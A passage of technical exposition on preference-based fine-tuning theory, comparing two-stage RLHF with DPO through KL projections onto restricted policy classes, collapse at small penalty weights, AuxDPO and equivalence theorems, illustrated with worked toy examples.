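where m is the combined probability of y₂ and y₃. The reference policy is the member with m = 0.5. Rewards affect the objective only through the reward of y₁, which is 0, and the average reward of the pair, which is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. The problem is now a choice between two options with reference probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 and rewards 0 and 1.4. By the formula for the tilted policy at β = 1,

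m = 0.5 exp(1.4) / (0.5 + 0.5 exp(1.4)) = 0.802.

This gives the policy (0.198, 0.481, 0.321), with a score of log(0.5 + 0.5 exp(1.4)) = 0.927. The unrestricted maximum is 1.027, so the restriction lowers the maximum by 0.100, which equals the KL divergence of this policy from the tilted one.

Any other rewards with 0 for y₁ and an average of 1.4 over the pair lead to the same policy:

| Reward | Tilted policy | Best policy in the class | Value lost |
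|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2) | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | (0.198, 0.481, 0.321) | 0.100 |
| (0, 1.4, 1.4) | (0.198, 0.481, 0.321) | (0.198, 0.481, 0.321) | 0 |
| (0, 2, 0.5) | (0.164, 0.728, 0.108) | (0.198, 0.481, 0.321) | 0.187 |

The three rewards rank y₂ and y₃ differently. Someone who sees only the trained policy and the reference can't recover the order. The implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), is (−0.927, 0.473, 0.473) for this policy, or (0, 1.4, 1.4) after adding 0.927 to each entry. y₂ and y₃ are tied, although under the original rewards labellers would prefer y₃ to y₂ 73% of the time.

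In the lossless case, the implicit reward recovers the original exactly, up to a constant for each prompt. Substituting the tilted policy's formula gives

β log( π*_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x),

and the last term doesn't depend on the response. For the unrestricted toy optimum, this is (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973), which is (0, 1, 2) shifted down by 1.027.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out which rewards are indistinguishable for policy classes in general, provided β is large enough to keep the policy near the reference. To a good approximation, two rewards then give the same policy exactly when their difference δ satisfies

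average over π_ref of δ(x, y) ∇ log π_ref(y|x) = 0,

where the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the network's parameters. This is one equation per parameter. With d parameters and a total of M prompt–response pairs, the reward can therefore change in at least M − d independent directions without affecting the policy.

The tied class has one parameter and three responses, which leaves two such directions. One adds the same amount to all three rewards. The other raises the reward of y₂ by 2 for every 3 it subtracts from that of y₃. In this class the condition is exact at every β. With an unrestricted table, the only such directions add a constant to all the rewards for a prompt. A language model has billions of parameters but far more possible responses, so many rewards must lead to nearly the same policy when β is large.

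### A guarantee that survives the projection

Even a lossy projection can't make matters worse on average, as judged by the reward being optimised. Suppose Π contains the reference policy and π̂ is an exact optimum in Π. The reference pays no penalty, so its score is just its average reward. Since π̂ scores at least as well,

average reward of π̂ − β KL(π̂‖π_ref) ≥ average reward of π_ref.

Moving the penalty to the other side gives

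average reward of π̂ ≥ average reward of π_ref + β KL(π̂‖π_ref).

The KL divergence is never negative, so the average reward can't fall. If the policy changes at all, the average reward must rise by at least the penalty, which is β times the KL divergence. In the tied class, the average reward rises from 0.700 to 1.123, a gain of 0.423, while the penalty is 0.196.

The argument requires only that π̂ score at least as well as the reference, so the guarantee also holds for an imperfectly trained policy that meets this condition. Developers can check the condition by estimating both scores from samples. In a related result, Shi and colleagues prove that, with a correct reward model and exact optimisation, two-stage RLHF reaches the best score of any policy in the class, even when the tilted policy is outside it. Gopalan and colleagues contrast the guarantee with DPO, which can lower the true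 average reward when the policy class is restricted.

The guarantee holds for the average over prompts, but results on individual prompts can get worse. For example, suppose a model is too weak to tell two equally common prompts apart. The first has rewards (0, 1, 2), the second has rewards (4, 1, 0), and both have the usual reference probabilities. The model must use the same distribution for both prompts. At β = 1, the best one is the tilted policy for the averaged rewards (2, 1, 1), which is (0.731, 0.161, 0.108). The average reward over both prompts rises from 1.50 to 1.73, but the average reward on the first prompt falls from 0.70 to 0.38. Real models can distinguish most prompts, but their shared parameters can produce a milder version of this trade-off.

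The guarantee also doesn't extend to labellers' true preferences if the reward model is wrong, and it requires that the model being trained can represent the reference policy. Ordinary fine-tuning meets this condition because training starts from the reference, but the condition may fail when a smaller model is trained against a larger model's reference policy.

### Reverse-KL and forward-KL projections

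Fitting a policy by maximum likelihood to samples from the tilted policy would also project the tilted policy onto Π, but it would minimise the forward KL, KL(π*_r‖π). In the tied class, the two projections nearly agree. The forward projection keeps the tilted policy's total probability on y₂ and y₃ and gives (0.179, 0.493, 0.328), while the reverse projection gives (0.198, 0.481, 0.321).

They can also differ drastically. Let a response consist of two tokens, each A or B, with a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if not. The reference gives all four responses equal probability. Suppose the model has to choose each token independently, so the second can't depend on the first. At β = 0.25 the policies are:

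| Policy | AA | BB | AB or BA | Share with matching tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted policy | 0.491 | 0.491 | 0.018 | 98% |
| A reverse-KL projection | 0.958 | 0.0005 | 0.042 | 96% |
| Forward-KL projection | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |

The reverse-KL projection matches nearly as often as the tilted policy, but almost always by answering AA. The forward-KL projection keeps AA and BB equally likely but gives wrong answers half the time. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) explains that, in general, when a target has several peaks, the reverse-KL projection (also called the information projection or I-projection) concentrates on one of them, while the forward-KL projection (or moment projection) averages over them.

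Osa and colleagues note that forward-KL projection is often easier than reverse-KL projection, since it only requires maximising the likelihood of a dataset. It is harder in RLHF because there are no samples from the tilted policy to train on. Reverse-KL projection requires only samples from the policy being trained, along with their rewards and their probabilities under that policy and the reference policy. The unknown partition function can be ignored because it does not depend on the policy being trained.

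When the penalty weight β is below 0.5, the two-token model has two reverse-KL projections with equal scores, one favouring AA and the other BB. At any β of 0.5 or more, the unique best policy in the class is the reference, so training changes nothing, although the tilted policy at β = 0.5 would produce matching tokens 88% of the time.

A reverse-KL projection is unique if the class is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The tied class is convex, but the two-token class is not, because an even mixture of always AA and always BB makes the second token depend on the first. For a log-linear class, Dymetman shows in the paper on exponential families that a forward-KL projection is unique if some member has the same average features as the target. Both example classes are log-linear, so each has only one forward-KL projection here. The policies that a neural network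 can represent are in general neither convex nor log-linear, so neither kind of projection is guaranteed to be unique.

Dymetman also derives an identity that resembles Pythagoras' theorem, with KL divergences in place of squared distances. If p is the forward-KL projection of a distribution q onto a log-linear class, then for every other member p′ of the class,

KL(q‖p′) = KL(q‖p) + KL(p‖p′).

In the tied class, with the tilted policy as q and the reference as p′, the divergence from q to p′ is 0.323. This is the sum of 0.100 from the tilted policy to its projection and 0.223 from the projection to the reference.

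Reverse-KL projections have a similar identity if linear equations define the class. The condition that y₂ and y₃ keep the ratio 3 to 2 is such an equation. For every policy π in the class,

KL(π‖π*_r) = KL(π‖π̂) + KL(π̂‖π*_r).

If we multiply both sides by β, the left side is the total shortfall of a trained policy. On the right, the first term is the part due to imperfect training, and the second is the part due to the restricted class. An untrained policy, which equals the reference, has a shortfall of 0.327. Training could recover 0.227 of this, but no policy in the class can recover the other 0.100. The formula can fail for other classes, but the shortfall still has the same two sources, which Dymetman calls the optimisation gap and the misspecification gap.

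### Collapse onto a few responses

With rewards of 1 or 0, the tilted policy approaches the filtered model (the reference conditioned on a correct answer) as β shrinks. Dymetman argues that a restricted class can turn this gradual approach into a collapse onto a few answers. If one policy gives correct answers with probability μ and another with probability μ′, the second has the higher score when

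μ′ − μ > β × (KL of the second from the reference − KL of the first from the reference).

As β falls, even a small advantage in accuracy outweighs a large difference in KL. In one of Dymetman's examples, the reference gives five responses, three of them correct, with probabilities (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25). One policy is right 93% of the time and almost keeps the reference's proportions among correct answers. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the third response 88% of the time. Their KL divergences from the reference are 0.44 and 1.22, so the second policy scores higher for any β below 0.064. This wouldn't matter if the policy class were unrestricted, because the filtered model would beat both. But many networks can't represent the filtered model and can easily memorise a single correct answer.

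Dymetman tests the argument on a model small enough for exact calculation. Responses consist of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a response is valid if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid. The base model, which is also the reference, has random, mildly uneven probabilities and generates a valid sequence about 35% of the time. In the trained policy, each token can depend only on the token just before it, so the policy can no longer use the first token when generating the last. Dymetman trains this policy on the usual objective with 8,000 steps of gradient ascent, computing all averages and gradients exactly.

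| β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is about 2.0 for the filtered model and zero for a policy with only one response. As β falls, the share of valid sequences rises to nearly 100%, but the policy's responses lose almost all their variety.

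Dymetman measures the distance to the filtered model by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of responses. This distance falls at first, as the policy gives up invalid sequences, then rises to about 0.67. The closest policy found in a search of the same class is at 0.37. The forward KL from the filtered model rises to about 6.3, while the lowest value in the class is 1.02. The pattern is the same across eight random base models. At β = 0.02, validity averages 99.6% and total variation distance averages 0.70.

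Dymetman concludes that the objective drives training towards a policy much worse than the class allows. This is true if the measure is closeness to the filtered model. But the best policy by forward KL gives valid sequences only about 39% of the time, barely more than the base model, so anyone who wants valid answers would reject it. It is fairer to compare the trained policy with the one in the class that scores highest on the objective that training was meant to maximise.

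We can work out that policy for very small β. For every output to be valid, the second token must determine the first, so different first tokens must lead to different second tokens. With only three possible second tokens, an always-valid policy can use at most three sequences. For example, it could use 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions. The filtered model gives these three about 51% of its probability, so the base model gives them about 0.51 × 0.35 = 0.18. The KL of this policy from the base model is −log 0.18, or about 1.7. Always answering 000 is equally valid but has a KL of about 2.2, so it scores lower at every positive β.

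The policy class therefore accounts for the reduction from nine valid sequences to three, and the optimiser for the reduction from three to one. The total variation distance from the filtered model is 0.49 for the three-sequence policy and 0.67 for the trained policy. The result at β = 0.2 is close to the three-sequence policy, and the collapse to one sequence appears only at smaller β. At those values the objective barely penalises this collapse, because the difference in score is about 0.4β, or 0.004 at β = 0.01.

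Another of Dymetman's tests supports this diagnosis. When the last token can depend on both earlier ones, the class contains the filtered model, yet gradient ascent from the base model still collapses at small β. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduces the collapse. Since both runs use the same class and objective, the difference must come from the path training takes.

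Dymetman prefers to aim for the filtered model with a different divergence. The reverse KL can't be used directly, because it is infinite for any policy that gives an incorrect answer positive probability. The forward KL is finite for such policies and penalises them for giving any correct answer too little probability. Dymetman reports that Kruszewski and colleagues (2026) obtained more varied answers from language models by using divergences closer to the forward KL, though with a trade-off between variety and precision. In the three-token model, using the forward KL would prevent the collapse onto 000, but about 61% of responses would be invalid.

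## When RLHF and maximum likelihood give the same policy

The claim that using a reward model in RLHF adds no information about human preferences rests on the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. It states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z holds no more information about X than Y does. Here X is what people prefer, Y is the comparisons and Z is the reward model's scores for newly sampled responses. Swamy and colleagues add that, given a reward model, one could in theory compute the optimal policy by working backwards from complete responses, without sampling from the policy.

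The inequality concerns only information, not the computation needed to use it. It also assumes that no other information enters the chain. A reward model that starts from a stronger pretrained network, or learns from a wider set of comparisons, does add information. If the direct method starts from the same network and uses the same comparisons, the two-stage procedure has no such advantage. Under some further conditions, both methods then produce exactly the same policy.

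### Fitting a policy directly to comparisons

The derivation of DPO starts from the implicit reward of the tilted policy, which is r(x, y) − β log Z(x). The last term is intractable, but it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between two rewards for the same prompt:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log( π*_r(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π*_r(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) ).

DPO puts the policy π that developers are training in place of π*_r and minimises

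−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

over the comparisons. This is the logistic loss from the first stage of RLHF, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model. Each comparison requires only the probabilities of two responses under two models, and training never has to sample a response.

The same cancellation is useful when the reward is already known. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, use the fact that r − β log(π/π_ref) is the same for all responses to a prompt when π is the tilted policy. In the toy problem, this quantity is (0, 1, 2) for the reference policy and 1.027 for all three responses under the tilted policy. Their method penalises differences in this quantity among sampled responses. When the samples come from the policy itself, the expected penalty over the whole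 distribution exactly equals the policy's shortfall from the optimal score, which is 0.327 for the reference policy.

Any policy with full support is the tilted policy for its own implicit reward, so the DPO loss is well defined for any such policy. If the policy class is restricted, however, the true reward may not be the implicit reward of any policy in the class, and DPO and RLHF can then give different policies.

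### Two equivalence theorems

Theorem 2.2 of Swamy and colleagues, like their projection lemma, sets β = 1 and replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus (the average of −log π under the policy), which removes the reference policy. They also assume that the available rewards are exactly the functions log π(y|x) for policies π in Π. Let r̂ be the reward in this class that fits the comparisons best, and let π̂ be the policy in Π that fits them best when log π serves as the reward. According to the theorem, π̂ is the policy in Π that maximises average r̂ plus entropy.

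The proof takes three steps.

1. Both fits minimise the same loss over the same set of functions. If the minimiser is unique, r̂ = log π̂.
2. The second-stage objective is therefore the average under π of log π̂ − log π, which equals −KL(π‖π̂).
3. The highest possible value is zero, and only π̂ attains it. Since π̂ was chosen from Π, the second stage returns it.

The first step uses three assumptions: matching classes, a unique optimum and an exact fit. The third step again requires exact optimisation, but it needn't separately assume that the optimum lies in Π. The theorem doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model to be true, or the dataset to be large or well chosen, so misleading data cause the same errors in both methods.

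Theorem 2.3 restores the reference policy and compares RLHF with DPO. The reward class still consists of the functions log π. Swamy and colleagues now assume that Π contains both the policy that fits best among all policies when the reward is log π and the policy π_DPO that minimises the DPO loss over all policies. Under these assumptions, RLHF with the fitted reward r̂ and the KL penalty returns π_DPO.

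Because the first of these policies is in Π, r̂ fits the comparisons as well as any reward could. Without restrictions on the policy, log(π/π_ref) can also match any reward up to a constant for each prompt. The two best fits must therefore agree up to such a constant:

log( π_DPO(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) = r̂(x, y) + c(x).

So π_DPO is proportional to π_ref exp(r̂), which makes it the tilted policy for r̂. Since it also belongs to Π, the projection in the second stage is lossless and RLHF returns it. (Swamy and colleagues write this step without the constant c(x), which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

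The theorem must assume that both policies lie in Π because it matches the reward class to log π, while DPO fits log(π/π_ref). Shi and colleagues instead match the reward class to β log(π/π_ref), up to constants. The two methods then fit the same function, and the policy with that implicit reward is already in Π. RLHF and DPO therefore give the same policy even if no policy in Π fits the comparisons well.

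Matching classes is still a strong condition. Developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same network, but this doesn't make the two sets of functions equal. A reward model maps the whole response to one number, while a policy's implicit reward has to be a sum of log-ratios for successive tokens.

The phrase "maximum likelihood" has a different meaning in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar and colleagues, 2026). The likelihood is the probability p that a model answers a prompt correctly, as judged by a program, and the method maximises the average of log p instead of p. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so a prompt with a 10% success rate gets a weight of 10, and one with a 50% rate gets a weight of 2. In practice, the method averages gradients over only the successful samples. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes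 the same objective and its emphasis on prompts where success is rare. Tajwar and colleagues report up to 20 times better efficiency than GRPO when sampling many answers at test time. Their objective involves no human comparisons and no KL penalty, so it is unrelated to the equivalence between RLHF and DPO.

### Ties between optima and unfinished training

Swamy and colleagues handle cases where the best fit isn't unique by applying the argument to sets of optima. The two methods then have the same set of solutions but may return different ones. Suppose any policy is allowed in the toy problem, but labellers have compared only y₁ and y₂. Every policy that makes y₂ 1.63 times as likely as y₁ minimises the DPO loss, whatever probability it gives y₃. RLHF also leaves the probability of y₃ undetermined, because the data don't determine y₃'s reward.

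One of these optimal policies is (0.376, 0.614, 0.010). Its average true reward is 0.63, compared with 0.70 for the reference. Whether a training run ends near this policy or a better one depends on the starting point and the optimiser, which the theorems don't cover. There may also be no optimum. If every labeller in the sample preferred y₂ to y₁, the loss would keep falling as the gap between their rewards grew.

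The theorems also apply only once optimisation is complete. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, point out that DPO has the same target policy as RLHF, but that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate (the probability that a judge prefers the policy's response to a competitor's). Moving the policy from the reference to (0.376, 0.614, 0.010) lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.582, but the win rate against the reference falls from 50% to 49%. This is because the drop in the probability of y₃, which the comparisons don't cover, outweighs the improvement on the compared pair.

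Zhang and Ranganath show that this mismatch can occur even when the comparisons come from the current policy. They recommend choosing among saved versions of a DPO model by win rate instead of loss. If the reward is correct, a higher value of the RLHF objective always means a higher average reward, a lower KL, or both.

### What the tied-response class shows

The class of policies that fixes the probabilities of y₂ and y₃ in the ratio 3 to 2 violates the assumptions of Theorem 2.3. Its policies have the form (1 − m, 0.6m, 0.4m), where m is the total probability of y₂ and y₃. The implicit rewards of y₂ and y₃ are always equal, so no policy in the class can represent the true reward (0, 1, 2).

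With unlimited comparisons and β = 1, the results are:

| Method | Comparisons | Joint probability of y₂ and y₃ |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with an unrestricted, correct reward | Enough to identify all reward differences | 0.802 |
| Direct likelihood (DPO) | Only y₁ with y₂ | 0.731 |
| Direct likelihood (DPO) | Only y₁ with y₃ | 0.881 |
| Direct likelihood (DPO) | Equal numbers of both | 0.806 |
| RLHF with y₂ and y₃ tied in the reward model | Equal numbers of both | 0.806 |

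Under direct likelihood, m is the predicted probability that a judge prefers y₂ to y₁, and also that a judge prefers y₃ to y₁. The best fit for m is therefore the overall share of these comparisons that y₁ loses. It loses 73.1% of those against y₂ and 88.1% of those against y₃. Comparisons between y₂ and y₃ don't affect the fit, because every policy in the class predicts an even split.

RLHF averages rewards instead of preference probabilities, with weights that come from the policy instead of the dataset. It therefore gives m = σ(1.4) = 0.802 for any dataset that identifies the reward.

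The result of 0.806 for equal numbers is close to 0.802 only by coincidence. The two methods agree exactly when 47.5% of the relevant comparisons involve y₃. Collecting comparisons from the policy itself wouldn't achieve this, because every policy in the class produces y₂ and y₃ in the ratio 3 to 2. Then 40% of the relevant comparisons would involve y₃, giving m = 0.791.

When the reward model also has to give y₂ and y₃ the same reward, the best fit to equal numbers of comparisons is (0, 1.424, 1.424). RLHF then gives m = σ(1.424) = 0.806, the same as DPO. This is the matched case that Shi and colleagues describe. With the restricted reward model, RLHF no longer reaches the best policy in the class, so it does slightly worse than before.

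The class also shows why Theorem 2.3 needs its extra assumption. If the available rewards are log π instead of log(π/π_ref), y₂'s reward always exceeds y₃'s by log 1.5, or 0.41, because every policy in the class makes y₂ 1.5 times as likely as y₃. Fitting this reward to equal numbers of comparisons and then applying the KL penalty gives m = 0.814, while DPO still gives 0.806. The classes match in the sense of the theorem, but the optimum over all policies lies outside Π.

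These differences lower the score only slightly compared with the best policy in the class, by 0.015 at m = 0.731 and by 0.022 at m = 0.881. In other classes the drop can be much larger.

### How clean data can lower the reward

Gopalan and colleagues describe what DPO computes in any policy class. With unlimited comparisons from a Bradley–Terry model with true reward r*, it chooses the policy whose implicit reward r minimises

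sum over pairs of n(y, y′) × KL( P*(y preferred to y′) ‖ P_r(y preferred to y′) ).

Here n(y, y′) is the number of times the dataset compares the pair, P* is the true preference probability and P_r is the probability under r. DPO projects the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards, weighting each pair by how often it is compared. (Gopalan and colleagues call this a reverse KL, but the true probabilities are the first argument, so it is a forward KL in the usual sense.) If r* is in the set, the weights don't matter as long as the comparisons connect all the responses. If r* is outside the set, changing which pairs labellers see can change the policy, even if every preference probability stays the same.

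The example has three responses, a, b and c, with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. Each policy in the class has a single parameter θ and gives a, b and c probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Raising the probability of a relative to c therefore lowers that of b relative to c, although b has the highest reward.

Suppose the dataset compares a with c ten times as often as it compares each other pair. People prefer a to c 73% of the time, and the easiest way to fit these comparisons, which make up most of the data, is to increase θ. The table compares this dataset with a balanced one. The last row shows the policy that maximises the RLHF objective with the true reward at β = 1, the value that reproduces the paper's DPO results.

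| Method | θ | Probabilities of a, b, c | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly a with c | 0.40 | (0.47, 0.21, 0.32) | 0.90 |
| DPO, equal numbers | −0.43 | (0.21, 0.48, 0.31) | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | (0.09, 0.66, 0.25) | 1.42 |

With the unbalanced dataset, DPO makes the best response the least likely and lowers the average reward below that of the reference. RLHF with a correct reward can't lower the average reward below the reference's. DPO's failure comes from the combination of a restricted policy class and unbalanced comparisons. Noise isn't responsible, since the calculation uses exact preference probabilities and an exact minimum of the loss, and the reference covers every response.

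A one-parameter policy is much less flexible than a language model, so the example proves only that such failures are possible. But the weights matter for a policy class of any size whenever the true reward lies outside the set of implicit rewards.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction, AuxDPO, which adds an offset δ to the implicit reward and fits it jointly with the policy. The offset is constrained so that it would leave the RLHF policy unchanged at large β, which requires the average of δ ∇ log π_ref under the reference policy to be zero. The offset then accounts for the part of the true reward that the policy can't express, so that part no longer distorts the policy.

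In the tied class, the correction recovers the RLHF policy exactly for any dataset that identifies all the reward differences. The implicit reward has the form (0, c, c), and the permitted offsets, up to a constant, satisfy 0.6 × (offset of y₂) + 0.4 × (offset of y₃) = 0. To reproduce the true reward (0, 1, 2), these offsets must be 1 − c and 2 − c, so c = 1.4 and the policy has m = 0.802, the same as RLHF.

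The correction is less accurate in the example with a, b and c. AuxDPO gives θ = −0.50 and an average reward of 1.20 for both the balanced and the unbalanced dataset, which removes the dependence on the data, but the RLHF optimum at β = 1 is about −1.00. The paper's large-β approximation gives exactly −0.50. Its proof that AuxDPO recovers the RLHF policy also applies only when β is large enough to keep the policy near the reference.

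For language models, AuxDPO learns one offset for each response in the dataset and adds a penalty for violating the condition. Gopalan and colleagues tested it on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and on two benchmarks, training either on part of the benchmark or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. AuxDPO improved the accuracy of preference judgements more than DPO did in all twelve combinations.

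They also measured how often the 8-billion-parameter model answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question:

| Training data | Before training | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| Part of MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 52.0% |

These gains are large, but they may not come from the mechanism in the theory. An 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the gradients for different responses are likely to be linearly independent. In that case, only zero offsets satisfy the condition exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The implementation enforces the condition only approximately, one batch at a time, and includes a term that keeps the offsets away from zero. Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO and two of its variants but not with two-stage RLHF, so the experiments don't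 show whether AuxDPO comes closer than DPO to the RLHF policy.

### Which class is too small

Restricting the policy class favours RLHF, but restricting the reward class can favour DPO. Shi and colleagues analyse all four combinations of restricted and unrestricted classes, assuming unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation. They judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Π contains the optimal policy | Π doesn't contain it |
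|---|---|---|
| **Reward class contains the true reward** | Both methods reach the optimum | RLHF is at least as good as DPO |
| **Reward class doesn't contain it** | DPO is at least as good as RLHF | Either can be better, and they tie if the classes match |

To show that RLHF can be strictly better than DPO, they use a policy class equivalent to the one with a, b and c, but with rewards (1, 1, 0). The class moves the probabilities of a and b in opposite directions, while the preference data are symmetric between them. If all pairs are compared equally often, DPO therefore stays at the reference policy for every β. RLHF can concentrate on either a or b, and at small β it almost never produces c.

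The reverse case has the same rewards but allows any policy, while the reward model must place c exactly halfway between a and b. The best fit then gives all three responses the same reward, so RLHF returns the reference policy, whereas DPO finds the optimal one. The comparisons show that c is worse, but the reward model can't represent this, which is the loss of information that the data-processing inequality permits.

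If both classes are too small but match each other, DPO can still beat RLHF when it collects new comparisons during training. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because labellers supply new preferences for responses that the current policy produces. Scores from a fixed reward model would not add this information. But new comparisons don't always help. In the example with rewards (1, 1, 0), the policy stays at the reference even with a sampling scheme designed to make DPO's updates resemble those of RLHF.

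Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using another model as the source of true rewards. When they froze half the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, RLHF did better than online DPO. When they trained the whole policy but only the last block and output layer of the reward model, online DPO did better. Online DPO also did better with both restrictions, which they attribute to the weak reward model.

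When the networks are of similar size, the policy class is probably more likely than the reward class to be too small, since generating good responses can be much harder than scoring them. The policy's target also combines the reward with the reference model's probabilities, which weight the rewards of all possible continuations of a token.

This can also make the policy harder to learn from limited data, even when both classes contain the right answer. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses, in which the reward depends on only k of d features of the first token. The policy's target for that token also includes the expected value of the second token, which can involve all d features. They prove that, with n comparisons, a reward model restricted to k features has an error of order k log d/n. For DPO, no estimation method can do better than order d/n once n is at least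 of order d², ignoring logarithmic factors.

The size of this advantage depends on how sparse the reward is. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Yao and colleagues in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. If the reward uses 5% of 1,000 features (k = 50, d = 1,000), k log d is about 345, so the theoretical advantage is roughly a factor of three, ignoring constants.

Finding the best k features is also computationally hard in general. For a practical method that penalises large weights, Shi and colleagues prove only an error bound of order √(k log d/n). In the range where their lower limit for DPO applies, this bound is larger than d/n, so it doesn't establish an advantage for this method. In their GPT-2 experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, however, a separate reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, particularly when data were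 scarce.

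## Restricting the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards

A reward can be easier to learn than a policy, as in Shi and colleagues' two-token task. Swamy and colleagues think RLHF benefits from this because it considers only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. If they are right, maximum likelihood over the same set of policies should do as well as RLHF. They prove that the two methods give the same policy under two conditions.

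### The theorem and its proof

Let R_sim be a class of simple rewards, for example those that a small network can compute. For each reward in the class, take the policy in Π that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty. These policies make up the simple-reward policy set, Π(R_sim). Theorem 3.1 of Swamy and colleagues compares two ways of choosing from it:

- RLHF finds the reward r̂ in R_sim that best fits the comparisons, then the policy π_RLHF in Π that is optimal for r̂.
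- Constrained likelihood searches Π(R_sim) for the policy π_sim whose implicit reward best fits the comparisons.

The two policies are the same if the tilted policy for r̂ lies in Π, which makes the projection lossless, and the implicit reward of π_sim lies in R_sim. Swamy and colleagues state this for β = 1 with an entropy bonus, but the argument also works with a reference policy and any β.

Write L for the logistic loss on the comparisons. For a policy, L is the loss of its implicit reward. The proof is then one line:

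L(π_sim) ≤ L(π_RLHF) = L(r̂) ≤ L(π_sim).

The first inequality holds because π_RLHF belongs to Π(R_sim), and π_sim is the best fit in that set. The equality holds because a lossless projection makes π_RLHF the tilted policy for r̂. Its implicit reward is r̂ − β log Z(x), which differs from r̂ only by a constant for each prompt, and such constants don't affect the loss. The last inequality holds because the implicit reward of π_sim lies in R_sim, and r̂ is the best fit in that set. All the losses are therefore equal, and if the best fit is unique, the two policies are identical.

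An implicit reward must count as simple whenever it equals a simple reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The toy optimum for the reward (0, 1, 2) has the implicit reward (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973). If R_sim contained only rewards whose first entry is zero, it would exclude this implicit reward, even though the policy is optimal for a reward in R_sim. The problem is worse for language models because log Z(x) can be a very complicated function of the prompt, so a small network that computes r may be unable to compute r − β log Z(x).

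In their ICLR 2026 submission, Swamy and colleagues replace the two conditions with the single condition that Π contains the tilted policy for every reward in R_sim. Every policy in the set then has a simple implicit reward, up to constants, so both original conditions follow.

The proof doesn't use simplicity, so it holds for any class of rewards R_sim. The theorem therefore shows only that both procedures choose the same policy from the restricted set, not that restricting the search improves the policy.

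### An example with equal steps

Take the toy problem's reference policy, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with β = 1, and call a reward simple if it has the form (0, c, 2c). Suppose y₂ beats y₁ in 80 of 100 comparisons and y₃ beats y₂ in 65 of 100.

With equal steps, the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same win rate, σ(c), for both pairs. The best-fitting rate is the overall share of wins, 145 out of 200 or 72.5%, so c = log(0.725/0.275) = 0.969. The second stage of RLHF then multiplies the reference probabilities by 1, exp(0.969) and exp(1.939) and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives the policy (0.187, 0.295, 0.519).

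Constrained likelihood searches over policies proportional to (0.5, 0.3 exp(c), 0.2 exp(2c)). Their implicit rewards are (0, c, 2c) minus log Z, so the predicted win rate is again σ(c) for both pairs. The best fit is again c = 0.969, which gives the same policy.

DPO without the restriction fits each step separately. The steps are log(0.80/0.20) = 1.386 and log(0.65/0.35) = 0.619, and the policy is (0.157, 0.377, 0.466). This policy fits the comparisons better than the restricted fit does, but whether it is the better policy depends on the true steps. If the true steps are equal, pooling the comparisons estimates the step with a standard error of about 0.16, compared with 0.25 and 0.21 for steps fitted separately. If the true win rates are 80% and 65%, the restricted fit will never recover them, however many comparisons the developers collect.

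### When the conditions fail

Suppose the network can represent only two policies, one with equal steps of 0.5 and one with equal steps of 1.5. Both have simple implicit rewards, but the tilted policy for c = 0.969 is missing, so the projection is lossy. Constrained likelihood selects the step of 0.5, which has the lower average loss (0.612 compared with 0.614). RLHF selects the step of 1.5, which has the higher score under the fitted reward (0.919 compared with 0.913). The two procedures select different policies because likelihood compares predicted win rates with the data, while the second stage of RLHF compares whole distributions over responses.

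Now suppose that the network can represent only two policies, (0.187, 0.295, 0.519) from the restricted fit and (0.157, 0.377, 0.466) from the unrestricted fit. RLHF returns the first with no loss. However, the second also belongs to the simple-reward policy set, because it is the best available policy for any reward with equal steps below 0.28. Its implicit reward has unequal steps and fits the comparisons better than any simple reward, so maximising the constrained likelihood selects it.

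The theorem can fail without RLHF failing. In the example with steps of 0.5 and 1.5, RLHF picks the policy with the higher score under the fitted reward, which is the better choice if that reward is correct.

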